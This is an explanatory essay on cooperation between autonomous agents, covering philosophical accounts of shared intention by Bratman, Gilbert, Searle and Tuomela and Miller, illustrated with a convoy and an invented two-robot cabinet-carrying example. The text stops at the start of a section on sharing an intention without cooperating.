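# How autonomous agents cooperate: avoiding harm, committing to a joint task and sharing intentions

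## Basic concepts and a worked example

Cooperation between autonomous agents is joint work by people, robots or programs that each choose their own actions. Two neighbours who carry a sofa upstairs cooperate, and so may two delivery robots or two programs that arrange a meeting for their users. In clear cases, the agents work towards something together without harming one another, each is committed to the job, and often they share an intention to do it. Many cases are less clear, and people who build such agents or judge whether they cooperate need terms to describe which of these features are missing.

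The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the modern discussion to the 1990s, when the philosopher Michael Bratman described the psychological processes at work when two people paint a house together. In the early 2000s, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues studied the question in child development and human evolution. Computer scientists had taken it up around 1990 because they wanted a formal account of teams that keep working together when something goes wrong. The newest subjects of study are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools.

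### Agents, goals and intentions

An autonomous agent is a person, robot or program that chooses its own actions to pursue its goals. Jennings and Wooldridge require an autonomous computer system to act without direct intervention by humans or other agents, and to control its own actions and internal state. *Intelligent agents*, the 1995 survey that gives this definition, also lists the ability to interact with other agents, to respond in a timely way to a changing environment, and to take initiative.

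Cooperation between agents is a problem because each agent controls its own actions. In ordinary object-oriented programming, a method runs when another part of the program calls it, but an autonomous agent decides for itself whether to carry out a request. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* use this difference to distinguish agents from objects. A programmer therefore can't make another owner's robot lift something just by calling a method, because the robot may refuse, or agree and then stop.

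Autonomy comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision about how far developers intend an agent to operate without involvement from its user, who may be another AI agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure these degrees. Cooperation requires fairly little autonomy. The agent needs enough control to decide whether to join a task and whether to continue with it. A program that executes a fixed workflow has no such choice, so calling it "committed" adds nothing to a description of the workflow.

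A goal is a state of affairs that an agent wants to bring about. An intention is a settled plan to act, which guides further planning and which the agent does not drop without reason. For example, a delivery robot might have the goals of a full battery and an empty loading dock. Once it decides to clear the dock before noon, it has an intention, and it schedules its charging around that work instead of repeatedly reconsidering which goal to put first.

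For a single agent, commitment is this resistance to being dropped. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), specify how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it can drop its goals. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use a version in which the agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved, is impossible, or no longer has a reason behind it. They add that the agent must do the intended action knowingly. A robot that accidentally knocks a parcel onto the right shelf has not carried out an intention to put it there.

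Some people doubt that a machine can have true intentions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges this doubt and uses "intention" broadly to mean whatever impels an agent to act. Intention in the sense of a settled plan is narrower and easier to check. If a language-model agent announces a plan and abandons it three steps later for no reason, it had no intention in this sense.

Two agents have a mutual belief when each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. If the belief is knowledge, the usual term is common knowledge. The endless chain causes trouble when messages might not arrive. Suppose one robot sends another the message "start at ten", and the second robot reads it. Both now believe that the start is at ten, but the sender doesn't know that its message arrived. The sender would learn this from an acknowledgement, but then the second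 robot wouldn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. People who stand face to face usually overcome this problem without noticing it.

A joint task is one that two or more agents undertake together. Those who take part are partners, and anyone else the task affects is an outsider. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two partners have a joint goal when each has the goal that they act together, they know together that they share this goal, and each has a role to coordinate with the other's. Because either may be tempted to opt out, they may begin with a commitment, which can be as brief as a proposal and a "Sure".

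### Traffic and convoys

Agents often act side by side without acting jointly. The standard illustration is road traffic, which *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) took from their earlier paper with Nunes. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate them, but nobody would call them a team. Drivers who decide to travel somewhere as a convoy are a team. Tambe (1997) repeats the example because the literature so often overlooks this difference, and says that teamwork involves coordination plus at least a common team goal and cooperation among the members.

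An observer can't always tell from people's movements whether they are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example from the philosopher John Searle in which picnickers scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece in that park. They are doing something together only when they dance, and Searle concludes that the difference lies in what they intend. Some philosophers don't accept that the difference is an inner state, but the example still shows the risk of judging whether people cooperated from a recording of who moved where.

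With the convoy, the difference shows when something goes wrong. Levesque and colleagues imagine two cars, one leading the other until the follower knows his way home. Suppose each driver intends this, and both mutually believe that each will do his part as long as the other does. They argue that this isn't enough, assuming that a rational agent has to abandon a goal once it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he drops the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away from a puzzled follower. If the follower recognises his own neighbourhood, he believes the goal is achieved and can pull over.

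One might reply that considerate drivers wouldn't behave like this. The more damaging part of the argument is that consideration doesn't help, because the mere possibility of such private discoveries does the harm:

- The leader makes a turn, and the follower wrongly concludes that he is lost and makes other plans for getting home.
- The follower stops with engine trouble, and the leader concludes that he now knows the way and drives on.
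- The leader would in fact stop if the follower did, but the follower doesn't know this, so he keeps a failing car on the road for fear of a misunderstanding.

The last case can be repeated at deeper levels of what each agent thinks the other will think, so matching intentions aren't enough to make a convoy, even when they are mutually believed.

A real convoy is robust against these problems. The leader signals the start, and the two drivers keep each other in sight. Neither pulls over without telling the other. The leader avoids anything that he believes would make the follower's part impossible. The follower signals when he knows his way, and the leader assumes he is still following until he gets that signal. Levesque and colleagues don't think the drivers have to agree on each of these points, since they should all follow from what acting together means. They formalize this as a joint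 persistent goal, a team commitment that includes a duty to tell partners when the goal is achieved or impossible. Kaminka and Tambe (2000) add that watching the other cars also lets a driver help if one breaks down.

All this signalling and watching takes effort. The reason to make that effort is obvious for a duet or a game of tennis, because nobody can do these alone. When agents could also reach a goal without working together, Cohen and Levesque argue in *Teamwork* that they accept the overhead in return for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. This claim describes what agents can expect from a team, but leaves open whether the benefits justify the effort in a given case.

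### One designer or several owners

The convoy argument rests on the assumption that both drivers want to get the follower home. Whether a builder can make a similar assumption depends heavily on where the agents come from. Durfee and Rosenschein (1994), in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two lines of research that differ on this point. In distributed problem solving, researchers start with agents that tell the truth, follow the protocol and perform tasks as promised, then ask how well the whole system works despite lost messages, delays and broken parts. In multi-agent systems, in the older and narrower sense of the term, each agent looks after its own payoff, and researchers have to find conditions under which agents will tell the truth and keep their promises.

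The Contract Net, a protocol for sharing out work in a network, shows how much simpler cooperation is when agents are assumed to be benevolent. An agent announces a task, eligible agents reply with honest bids on how well they expect to do it, and the best bidder gets the job. Agents work for one another without asking for a reason or payment. Durfee and Rosenschein point out that benevolence still does not guarantee cooperation. An important task can go unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy with work that others could have done. Agents that share a goal can also swamp each other with unnecessary information, much as people trying to help get in each other's way.

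Agents usually share a goal if they have one designer and not if they have different owners, but Durfee and Rosenschein found no clear boundary between the two kinds of system. The two sides in a labour negotiation both want to reach a contract, but they want very different ones. A single designer might set only a few laws that every agent obeys and let their plans and goals vary. Because well-meaning agents can interfere with each other, an observer may not be able to tell from their behaviour which kind of system they belong to.

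Agents with separate owners can also cooperate. Durfee, writing later on distributed problem solving, lists other reasons besides common design for a group to work together: the payoffs may come only through collective effort, or rules may penalize agents that act alone.

Work on language-model agents uses the same division. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts systems into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive ones. Its cooperative examples include MetaGPT, which assigns agents roles such as project manager, architect and developer on a software job. In a mixed-motive system, each agent balances a private payoff against a shared one. Most realistic environments are of this kind, according to the survey. *Even More Deception* (2026) studies the mixed case through social deduction games, where some players are hidden adversaries and the experimenters also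 alter the objectives of selected agents. The players cannot assume that everyone pursues the same goal, a situation the paper compares to auctions and climate agreements. Agents can therefore have different goals even when one team sets them all up, as in these experiments.

### Three questions

Someone who watches agents at work, or is about to switch them on, therefore has three things to find out:

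1. Does the work harm anyone, whether a partner or an outsider?
2. Is each agent committed to the joint task?
3. Do the agents share an intention to do it?

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bratman the example of a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together and harm its residents. Many polluters, each pursuing a private project, can wreck an environment that none of them intended to affect.

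Contributing to a project is also different from being committed to it. The same encyclopedia entry imagines a graduate student whose physics funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student does useful rocket research but doesn't care about the race. Even intending to do one's own part may not amount to commitment if that part is defined narrowly enough. In a case built on Margaret Gilbert's example of two people walking together, one walker's part is to keep a certain pace, and he can intend to do that while planning to trip his partner.

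Philosophers disagree about what shared intention is. Some build it out of ordinary individual intentions, while others treat it as a distinct kind of attitude. They also disagree about whether cooperation needs it. The philosophical paper *Cooperation* argues that people who fill the roles of a structured organisation can cooperate without sharing intentions. This is why the third question has to be separate from the second.

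### Three robots, a cabinet and a charger

In an invented example, robots A and B work in the same building and have different owners. Each can earn 2 by carrying parcels alone, or they can carry a heavy cabinet together and earn 5 each. If one starts on the cabinet and the other doesn't come, the first earns 0 and the other still earns 2 from its parcels.

Robot C takes no part in this and normally earns 4. The short route for the cabinet blocks C's charger and reduces C's earnings to 1. A longer route keeps the charger free, so C still earns 4, but the extra distance reduces A's and B's earnings to 4 each.

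| What happens | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint task: A and B carry parcels | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| A starts on the cabinet, B carries parcels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A and B carry the cabinet by the short route | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| A and B carry the cabinet by the long route | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

(If B starts and A stays away, the first two numbers in the second row change places.)

Neither A nor B gains by letting the other down, but each may doubt that the other will turn up. If B lifts, A does better by lifting too, getting 5 or 4 instead of 2. If B stays with its parcels, A does better by staying with its own, getting 2 instead of 0. Each therefore needs some reason to believe that the other will lift, and their owners have given them no common instructions that would provide one.

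C earns 3 less by the short route than with no joint task. Whether that counts as harm depends on the baseline, the situation with which the outcome is compared. Comparing total earnings with those of no joint task would not protect C, because the short route raises the total from 8 to 11. The long route has the highest total and leaves nobody worse off than with no joint task. A single owner of all three robots who wanted the most money would choose it without considering C separately. But A and B, if left to choose for themselves, would each earn 1 more by the short route than by the long one.

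The convoy's problems can also arise when A and B carry the cabinet. Suppose that halfway along, A discovers that the cabinet won't fit through the last door. If A had only its own intention to carry the cabinet, it may put down its end and go back to its parcels without telling B why. Or suppose that A plans to take the short route and B the long one. Each intends that they carry the cabinet, but at the first corner they pull in different directions.

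## Choosing an account of shared intention

Robots A and B each intended that they carry the cabinet, but they pulled it in different directions at the first corner. Philosophers have given four well-known accounts of what else a shared intention requires. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller look at what each partner believes about the others. John Searle holds that each partner needs a special kind of intention. Michael Bratman thinks ordinary intentions are enough if they have the right contents and connections, while Margaret Gilbert thinks the partners have to commit themselves together. Anyone who builds A and B has to choose among these accounts, at least implicitly, because each requires a robot to represent different things.

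### Intending to do one's part

Tuomela and Miller opened the modern debate in 1988 with an analysis of the we-intention, the intention that an individual has when taking part in something a group does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their view, a member of a group has a we-intention to do X if she

1. intends to do her part in X,
2. believes that the conditions for the success of X obtain, and
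3. believes that the members of the group mutually believe this.

For A, this means intending to lift one end of the cabinet, believing that B will lift the other end and that they can manage it together, and believing that both robots believe this. Someone who can already build a single agent with intentions and beliefs needs nothing new. Philosophers call such an account reductive because it explains the we-intention using states that an agent also has when acting alone.

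Searle's counterexample is a graduating class at a business school. The graduates have learnt Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, according to which people help everybody by pursuing their own interests. Each intends to pursue his selfish interests and thereby to do his part in helping humanity, and they mutually believe that they will all do so. They satisfy the three conditions, but they go off to separate careers and do nothing together. Searle thought that they would be acting together if they had made a pact to help humanity in this way. We could add the condition that each graduate intends to do his part in a *cooperative* activity, but Searle pointed out that this would be circular, because acting together is what the account is meant to explain.

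*Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) shows that the problem is more general, using a version of the game Hawk-Dove in which two people want the same resource. If both offer to share, each gets 2. If one demands everything and the other backs down, the one who demands gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both demand everything, they fight and each gets −5. It is a Nash equilibrium for one to demand and the other to back down, because each does the best she can given what the other chooses. Suppose both know that the person in the first position almost always demands and the person in the second almost always backs down. The first then intends to demand, expects the second to back down, believes that the second expects the demand, and so on. By Tuomela and Miller's core conditions, they have a we-intention that the first takes everything.

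Tuomela and Miller restrict their analysis to joint social actions and require each agent to act in order that the participants succeed in the whole action. Gold and Sugden allow that these conditions may exclude some cases, such as two people who each overfish because each does better that way whatever the other does. But they can't see how the conditions exclude Hawk-Dove, and stipulating that the action is joint assumes what the analysis was supposed to explain.

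The same thing can happen to A and B. If each stays with its parcels because it expects the other to do the same, they meet the core conditions as well as two robots that lift. The convoy shows a further weakness, because private discoveries broke up an arrangement that Levesque and colleagues identify as essentially Tuomela and Miller's model.

### A basic kind of intention

Searle concluded that we-intentions are a basic kind of state that can't be reduced to individual intentions, even combined with mutual beliefs. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes Searle's two constraints on any account of we-intentions. The first is that society consists only of individuals, so there is no group mind to have intentions. The second is that the structure of a person's intention can't depend on whether he is right about his surroundings. Searle's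 we-intention is therefore in one person's head, and someone can have it without a partner. A man who thinks he is helping to push a stalled car intends that *we* push it, even if the other man is only stretching his calves or isn't there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes much of the debate as an attempt to reconcile the claim that collective intentions are irreducible with the claim that every intention belongs to an individual.

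Each participant also intends his own contribution. In Searle's example, Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours. According to Searle, Jones intends that "we" make the sauce by means of his stirring, much as someone fires a gun by pulling the trigger. Separate intentions to stir and to pour aren't enough for a shared intention, since Jones might merely notice Smith pouring and take advantage of it, while Smith doesn't care what Jones does.

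Searle leaves out the connection between the partners. If one friend intends that they go to the beach this afternoon and the other intends that they work in the library, each has an intention of Searle's kind, but they don't share one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle says nothing about how two such intentions must fit together. Gold and Sugden add that he hasn't excluded Hawk-Dove either, because the first player could intend that "we" play this combination by means of his demanding everything. Searle might answer that this isn't cooperation towards a collective goal, but he analyses neither cooperation nor collective goals. Ludwig accepts Searle's two constraints but sees no need for a basic state. He thinks that a we-intention differs from other intentions in its content, and Bratman also looks for the difference there.

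### Bratman's interlocking plans

Bratman starts from how one person organises her own activity over time. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives the example of his plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial, since it leaves open how he will get from the airport to her house. But it puts him under rational pressure to find the means in time, to avoid conflicting plans, and not to reconsider it without new information. Bratman proposes that these same pressures will lead people to act together if their intentions have a suitable social content. He offers his conditions as sufficient for a shared intention, and allows that some other arrangement could serve the same function.

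His 1993 version had three conditions. Each partner intends that they do the thing, each intends that they do it because of both intentions and by way of subplans that mesh, and all this is common knowledge. He added more in his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, which Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, examines condition by condition. Together with the 2022 lecture, the book gives this list for two people who share an intention to travel to Boston:

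1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together. This excludes someone who intends only his own part, like the walker who keeps pace while planning to trip his partner.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention. This excludes what Bratman, in lecture slides, calls the "mafia sense" of going together, in which one throws the other into the trunk of his car.
3. Each intends that they do so by way of subplans that mesh, and by responding to each other's plans and actions in a way that keeps the trip on course. This excludes tricking the other into going. It also excludes two people who intend to paint the same house, one all green and the other all purple.
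4. Each believes that they will get there if both intentions last, and that each intention depends on the other. This excludes people who think of themselves as going it alone.
5. The intentions really do depend on each other, so that each lasts, other things equal, if and only if the other does. This excludes a traveller who would carry on regardless.
6. All this is common knowledge, or at least largely out in the open. This excludes partners who hide their intentions and so can't deliberate together about the trip.

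The trip itself counts as a shared activity only if the shared intention also brings it about by leading them to respond to each other on the way.

The second condition rules out some cases even when everyone means well. Ludwig imagines four singers whose apartments open onto a courtyard. Each has chosen the national anthem as an audition piece and knows that the other three have too, but doesn't know that they also know about the shared choice. They all practise at six with the windows open, and each intends that they sing the anthem together by singing along. They do sing it together, but they don't intentionally sing it together, because nobody's plan treats the others as sharing it.

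Ludwig argues that the first three conditions are enough. In a high-stakes situation, people might form those intentions with little confidence that they will succeed or that the others will keep their intentions. If they then succeed as intended, they have acted together intentionally, so a shared intention can't require the remaining conditions. He compares adding them to requiring everyone to wear orange hats, although he accepts that they make the intentions more stable. This is a good argument for a shorter definition, but not for building robots without the extra conditions, because a builder wants intentions that last.

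### Subplans that mesh

Subplans mesh when there is some way of doing the joint task that carries out all of them. They don't have to be identical. If one painter wants cheap paint and the other wants to buy it from a particular shop, they can buy cheap paint at that shop. The subplans also don't have to mesh from the start. In his slides, Bratman notes that the intention to make them mesh may come first and frame the bargaining that gets them to mesh. A's subplan for the short route and B's for the long one didn't mesh. If both robots had intended their subplans to mesh, they would have had reason to agree on what to do at the corner before either pulled.

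The reasons behind the plans can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rival parties whose representatives pass laws together, each for reasons that the other finds unacceptable. A and B likewise don't need the same reason for moving the cabinet, so they can move it together even when their owners want different things.

It is less clear how much of the partners' plans must mesh. Bratman requires partners to intend that their plans mesh in every detail. In a counterexample from Ludwig, Sue and Jake agree to paint a house by starting on opposite sides and working clockwise, but because of a misunderstanding Jake starts further round than Sue thinks. They still finish the house, and they seem to have painted it together intentionally.

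Requiring only that partners' plans mesh to some degree counts too many cases as shared intention, though. Ludwig describes two mafiosi from rival families in Miami, each with orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows the other's plan, and the plans fit perfectly until they reach a deserted lot, where each is confident he can overpower the other. Ludwig suggests that partners need to agree on their roles within some margin of error, but he doesn't say exactly how wide that margin is.

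### Circularity and control

Bratman's first condition is that each partner intends that "we" act. If "travelling together" already means travelling with a shared intention, the account is circular in the way Searle complained about. Bratman therefore describes the activity neutrally, so that two people who merely happen to take the same plane also travel together. The other conditions make the trip cooperative. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003), an MIT course note, calls this distinction between neutral and cooperative activity somewhat superfluous, but without it the first condition would take for granted what the account sets out to explain.

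Gold and Sugden doubt that Bratman has fully escaped circularity, because the Hawk-Dove players also seem to fit his basic idea, since each intends the outcome partly because the other does. Bratman's view is that each partner aims for the other's intention to be effective, as well as treating it as data. His 1992 account also required that in at least some circumstances each would help the other with a new problem. Gold and Sugden object that he describes this helping and responding only informally, and relies on his readers' prior understanding of cooperation. Robots don't have that understanding, so a builder has to specify which of B's actions should change A's plan and what help A will give. With those details specified, the robot's design isn't circular, whether or not Bratman's definition is.

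The other objection is about control. Searle observed that no football player has the team's pass play as the entire content of his intention, since no one can carry out a pass play by himself. *Two Objections to Bratman*, a set of lecture slides, uses this remark against Bratman's view. David Velleman similarly argued that a person can intend only what he thinks is up to him to decide. On this view, he can't intend that he and a friend dine together if the friend also has a say, because the matter isn't up to him alone.

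Bratman first replied, in 1997, that people often intend things that partly depend on what they can only predict. Someone can intend to work on his tan this afternoon if he can reasonably expect sun. His later reply, in his lecture, relies on the fifth condition. If each partner's intention will last as long as the other's does, and partly because of it, then each can be confident that they will act together if she keeps intending to. In that sense each controls whether they act, and neither has taken the decision away from the other. Predicting that a partner will do something doesn't make her action any less voluntary, which is a reply to the worry that someone who forecasts her behaviour like the weather isn't really acting with her.

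In Velleman's own solution, each partner intends to act on condition that the other intends likewise. But A can intend to lift the cabinet if B does, and B can intend to lift it if A does, without either of them ever lifting it.

Bratman's reply has a related gap at the start of a task. It works once A has reason to expect that B's intention will match its own, but A and B had no such reason when each doubted that the other would turn up. Bratman names three sources of interdependence: the task may be worth doing only jointly, it may be possible only with both partners, or they may have exchanged promises. The cabinet needs two robots, so each has a reason to stop if the other stops, but that doesn't give either one a reason to think the other will begin.

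### How much partners have to understand

Several psychologists have claimed that children act jointly from around their first birthday, for example when tidying up toys, and that this helps them come to understand minds. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, argues that joint action as Bratman describes it couldn't have this effect. Partners who meet Bratman's conditions have intentions about each other's intentions, so they must already have much of the understanding that joint action is supposed to produce. Butterfill doesn't base the argument on what two- and three-year-olds can do, because the evidence about ages is controversial. *Intentional joint agency* (2013) starts from a similar worry, that young children cooperate long before they have this understanding, and proposes a "lite" notion of shared intention.

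Bratman answers first that the complicated contents may be only tacit. A person may consciously intend just that "we do this together" and still be disposed to keep track of the other's plans, and to be annoyed with himself when he fails to support them. Second, Bratman claims only to give sufficient conditions for shared intention, so different psychological mechanisms could also produce it.

Butterfill takes up this second possibility by asking what the work is. Some of it requires no thoughts about intentions. Colleagues who often meet for lunch at a set place and time can coordinate just by fixing a date. But when partners are unfamiliar or their aim is new, they have to monitor each other's plans, and a general ability to do this includes the ability to form intentions about intentions. Some of young children's joint actions involve new aims or unfamiliar partners. Butterfill concludes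 that there is more than one kind of joint action. The simpler kind requires a shared goal but no shared intention, and Bratman may still be right about the other.

The lunch example also applies to machines. Robots that follow one designer's routine may coordinate without representing each other's intentions. A and B have different owners and no shared routine, so they are more like the unfamiliar partners.

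### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert (1990) argues in *Walking Together* that an account built from personal goals or intentions misses what partners owe each other. In her example, Sue Jones is out walking alone when Jack Smith starts to walk beside her. She argues that even if each would like to walk with the other and both know this, these matching goals don't explain why people who are walking together have obligations to each other and a right to complain.

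Now suppose that Sue and Jack really are out for a walk together, and he draws ahead without noticing. If he wants them to walk side by side, he is acting against his own interests. Gilbert says that Sue is also entitled to rebuke him, which she might do by calling out his name impatiently or telling him that he will have to slow down. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert uses two other walkers, Marta and José, to connect this entitlement with obligation. To say that Marta has the standing to demand that José keep walking, or to rebuke him for stopping, is to say that he has an obligation to her to keep walking.

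According to Gilbert, this standing comes from a joint commitment. Once Sue and Jack have each openly expressed a readiness to be committed with the other, they are the "plural subject" of a goal, roughly that of walking alongside each other. A person can cancel a personal decision alone, but Sue and Jack must both agree before they change the plan, end the walk or release one of them from the joint commitment.

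So a partner who privately loses interest is still bound. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) uses this to test rival accounts. She holds that people can share an intention without each having a matching personal intention.

Gilbert treats joint commitment as a basic notion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that she has renamed the obligations instead of explaining them. She does clarify the notion somewhat by comparing how joint and personal commitments begin and who can end them. This comparison helps explain when people are jointly committed and what follows, but it is less helpful in explaining why expressing readiness should bind two people.

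The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further doubts about how a joint commitment begins. Everyone might express readiness without anyone actually committing. And if expressing readiness to each other is itself a shared activity, it would seem to need an earlier joint commitment. Tuomela (2005), in *We-intentions revisited*, avoids a similar regress in his own theory with the Bulletin Board View, on which people can form a joint intention by relying on presuppositions they already accept, with no prior agreement or joint intention.

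These doubts are less serious for machines. A designer can specify that the commitment begins when each robot has received a certain message from the other, although lost messages remain a problem.

### Whether obligation is part of a shared intention

Bratman agrees that partners commonly have obligations to each other. He thinks these obligations have a further source, such as a promise or one partner deliberately leading the other to rely on him, and that whoever claims such an obligation has to defend the moral principle behind it. He gives hard cases for any general connection between shared intention and obligation: two people walk together briefly, one has coerced or deceived the other into taking part, or they torture someone together. He also imagines that partners who have been reading Ayn Rand, a novelist and champion of self-interest, and who insist they have no obligations to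 each other, could still play together in a string quartet. Each fits his part to the others' because he intends that they play by way of meshing subplans. These intentions, together with the players' skill, explain how they manage to play.

The raid on the village is another such case. Bratman argues that the pillager has no right to complain when the plunderer slacks, because nobody can have an obligation to do his share of a raid. Gilbert replies that this shows only that the obligation isn't moral. She holds that partners have such non-moral obligations even when one has coerced the other into joining.

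Gilbert's reply makes her view hard to refute by example. Whenever someone finds a case in which the partners seem to owe each other nothing, she can answer that they owe each other something non-moral. But she has a strong point that the obligation is owed to a particular person. Jack owes it to Sue to slow down, and Sue can release him while a passer-by can't. On Bratman's account, a partner who knowingly lets the other down is irrational, but that alone gives the other no special standing. A promise would, and Bratman thinks some partners have exchanged promises and others haven't. The quartet suggests that he is right to leave obligation out of the definition of shared intention, and Ludwig agrees with him.

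Abraham Roth's position lies between these two. In his account, partners have commitments to one another, but each can revise or drop the intention alone when circumstances change. The others then have to go along with the change unless they think it is based on a mistake.

### What robots A and B would have to represent

Suppose A and B are halfway done with the cabinet when B gets an offer of other work that pays 7. If B leaves, A earns nothing. The four accounts differ in what A has to represent and in what happens next.

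| Account | What A represents | What happens when B gets the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tuomela and Miller | Its own part, the belief that B will do its part, and the belief that both believe this | B can drop its part, and A's belief turns out false |
| Searle | The task as "ours", with its own lifting as a contribution | Searle doesn't say what connects A's intention with B's |
| Bratman | The joint task, B's intention and subplans, and their dependence on A's own | The offer is new information, so B may reconsider; B owes A something only if, for example, it promised |
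| Gilbert | A commitment that both have expressed, and who has to agree to end it | B needs A's consent to leave, and A may demand that B stay |

Tuomela and Miller's list is the easiest to implement. It may be enough for robots with the same owner and a fixed routine, since neither is likely to receive a better offer. One useful idea from Searle is to store A's lifting as part of their carrying the cabinet, so that A has no reason to keep lifting if the cabinet won't fit through the door. But Searle treats the shared intention as a basic state and doesn't explain how to link it to whatever B has stored.

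Bratman's conditions are the most useful for planning, because A can check most of them. It can ask B for its route, compare the two subplans, look for a way to carry out both, and watch whether B is still taking part. However, A needs a model of B's plans. The conditions also leave a gap when the task fails. Once A discovers that the cabinet won't fit through the last door, it has reason to drop its intention, and it is then no longer under rational pressure to help B or even to warn it.

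Under Gilbert's kind of joint commitment, A can't end the task alone, so it has to raise the problem with B. The same rule applies when one robot gets a better offer, which is likely to cause failures when the robots have different owners. But the rule can be too strict, since B shouldn't need A's consent to stop when B's battery is failing or when continuing would hurt someone. Roth's rule is one way to relax it, and the owners could also agree in advance on when either robot may leave.

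The best design for A and B therefore represents the task and subplans as Bratman describes and adds an explicit commitment with rules for release. Computer scientists have defined team commitments that partly serve this purpose. Bratman and Gilbert could both accept a robot with this design, and would disagree only about whether the commitment is part of the shared intention or added to it.

The disagreement between Bratman and Gilbert matters when judging whether robots share an intention. If two robots have interlocking intentions and meshing plans but no commitment to each other, they share an intention according to Bratman but not according to Gilbert. Whether they can cooperate without a shared intention is a separate question.

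## Judging whether a joint action is cooperative

Suppose B carries its end of the cabinet only because A has threatened to disable B. The two robots may still have interlocking plans to move the cabinet, but most people would hesitate to call the work cooperative. Workers on an assembly line, by contrast, seem to cooperate even if they share no intention. We therefore need a test for cooperation that is separate from the test for shared intention.

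### Bratman's three marks

In a 1992 paper, Bratman described what he called shared cooperative activity. It has three marks, which Hoffman lists as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Salice and Satne (2020), in *Helping Others in Interaction*, apply Bratman's conditions to two philosophers, Alba and Simon, who decide over coffee to write a paper together:

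- **Mutual responsiveness:** each keeps track of what the other is doing and adjusts to it in ways that move the paper forward.
- **Commitment to the joint activity:** each intends that they write the paper, partly by way of the other's intention.
- **Commitment to mutual support:** when Alba notices that a conclusion in Simon's part doesn't follow, she takes time to repair the argument, although she has plenty of other work.

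Mutual support doesn't require partners to intend to benefit each other. Salice and Satne point out that the hole in Simon's argument is also an obstacle for Alba, so if she intends that they write the paper, it would be irrational for her not to fix it.

People can be responsive to each other without the two commitments. Bratman says that strangers who walk alongside each other on a crowded sidewalk respond to each other in complex ways to avoid colliding, but aren't yet walking together.

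Coercion is harder to classify. *Joint Action*, a set of lecture notes, describes people who intend to walk together because they are threatened with guns. Since they do intend it, they may share an intention in Bratman's sense. In a comment quoted in the notes, he says that such an activity "seems ill-described as a cooperative activity" but may still be a shared intentional one. He reserves "shared cooperative activity" for cases without coercion, and admits that he is partly stipulating how to use the words.

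On this view, cooperative activities are a subclass of the activities that come from shared intentions. Bratman may not think all cooperation fits this view, since he offers only sufficient conditions.

### Cooperating without a shared intention

In *Cooperation*, the philosopher Jules Salomone-Sehr argues that people can cooperate in doing something without sharing an intention to do it. To avoid depending on any one account of shared intention, he assumes only that people who share an intention have a goal or plan in common, perhaps a vague one, and that either each of them intends it or the group as a whole does.

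In his main case, a worker on a large firm's assembly line does her job well and gets on with her colleagues and boss. She doesn't care about the firm's profits and has no idea what her work contributes to the finished product. She and the other employees seem to cooperate, although there is no goal or plan that all of them intend.

Salomone-Sehr distinguishes purposes from intentions in response to the possible objection that the firm itself intends to make a profit. The purpose of staggered shifts may be to raise productivity, even if the people who work them aren't committed to raising it. Similarly, the purpose of driving below the speed limit is to reduce accidents, even for a driver who only wants to avoid a ticket.

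Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a stronger version of the reply, that a group can have intentions of its own if it has a procedure for combining its members' attitudes. A hiring committee that votes on selection criteria, for example, may end up intending to hire a candidate whom no member personally intends to hire. To rule out such group intentions, Salomone-Sehr imagines a firm whose director makes every decision alone. The intentions behind the work are then the director's, not the group's, but the employees still seem to cooperate. They don't need a joint commitment of Gilbert's kind either, because they may not have created their own roles and may not be working toward a shared goal.

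A second case involves no organisation. Claude is climbing the wall at his gym when his friend Dominique, who wants to practise teaching, starts telling him which holds to grab. Claude would rather be left alone, but he follows her instructions because he doesn't want to upset her and expects her to turn to her own workout soon. Only Dominique intends that she guide him up the wall. They don't even have to agree about particular holds. She might name one she thinks is out of his reach, to draw his attention to nearby holds for his next attempt, and he might reach it with a special effort.

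Dominique wants to practise teaching and Claude wants to avoid upsetting her, so the intentions that guide them differ. Both may also intend to have fun or to do something together, but Salomone-Sehr argues that an intention this vague wouldn't guide what they do, so it explains nothing. There is no joint commitment either, because Claude could politely leave without Dominique's permission and she would have no right to rebuke him.

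The firm is the more convincing case. A critic can say that Claude is humouring Dominique, not cooperating with her. Salomone-Sehr answers that their actions mesh as parts of a single plan, but this will persuade only someone who already thinks such meshing is enough for cooperation. It is harder to deny that the firm's employees cooperate. A defender of shared intentions could look for intentions shared only by neighbours on the assembly line, but these wouldn't connect employees in different departments who never meet.

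### Sharing an intention without cooperating

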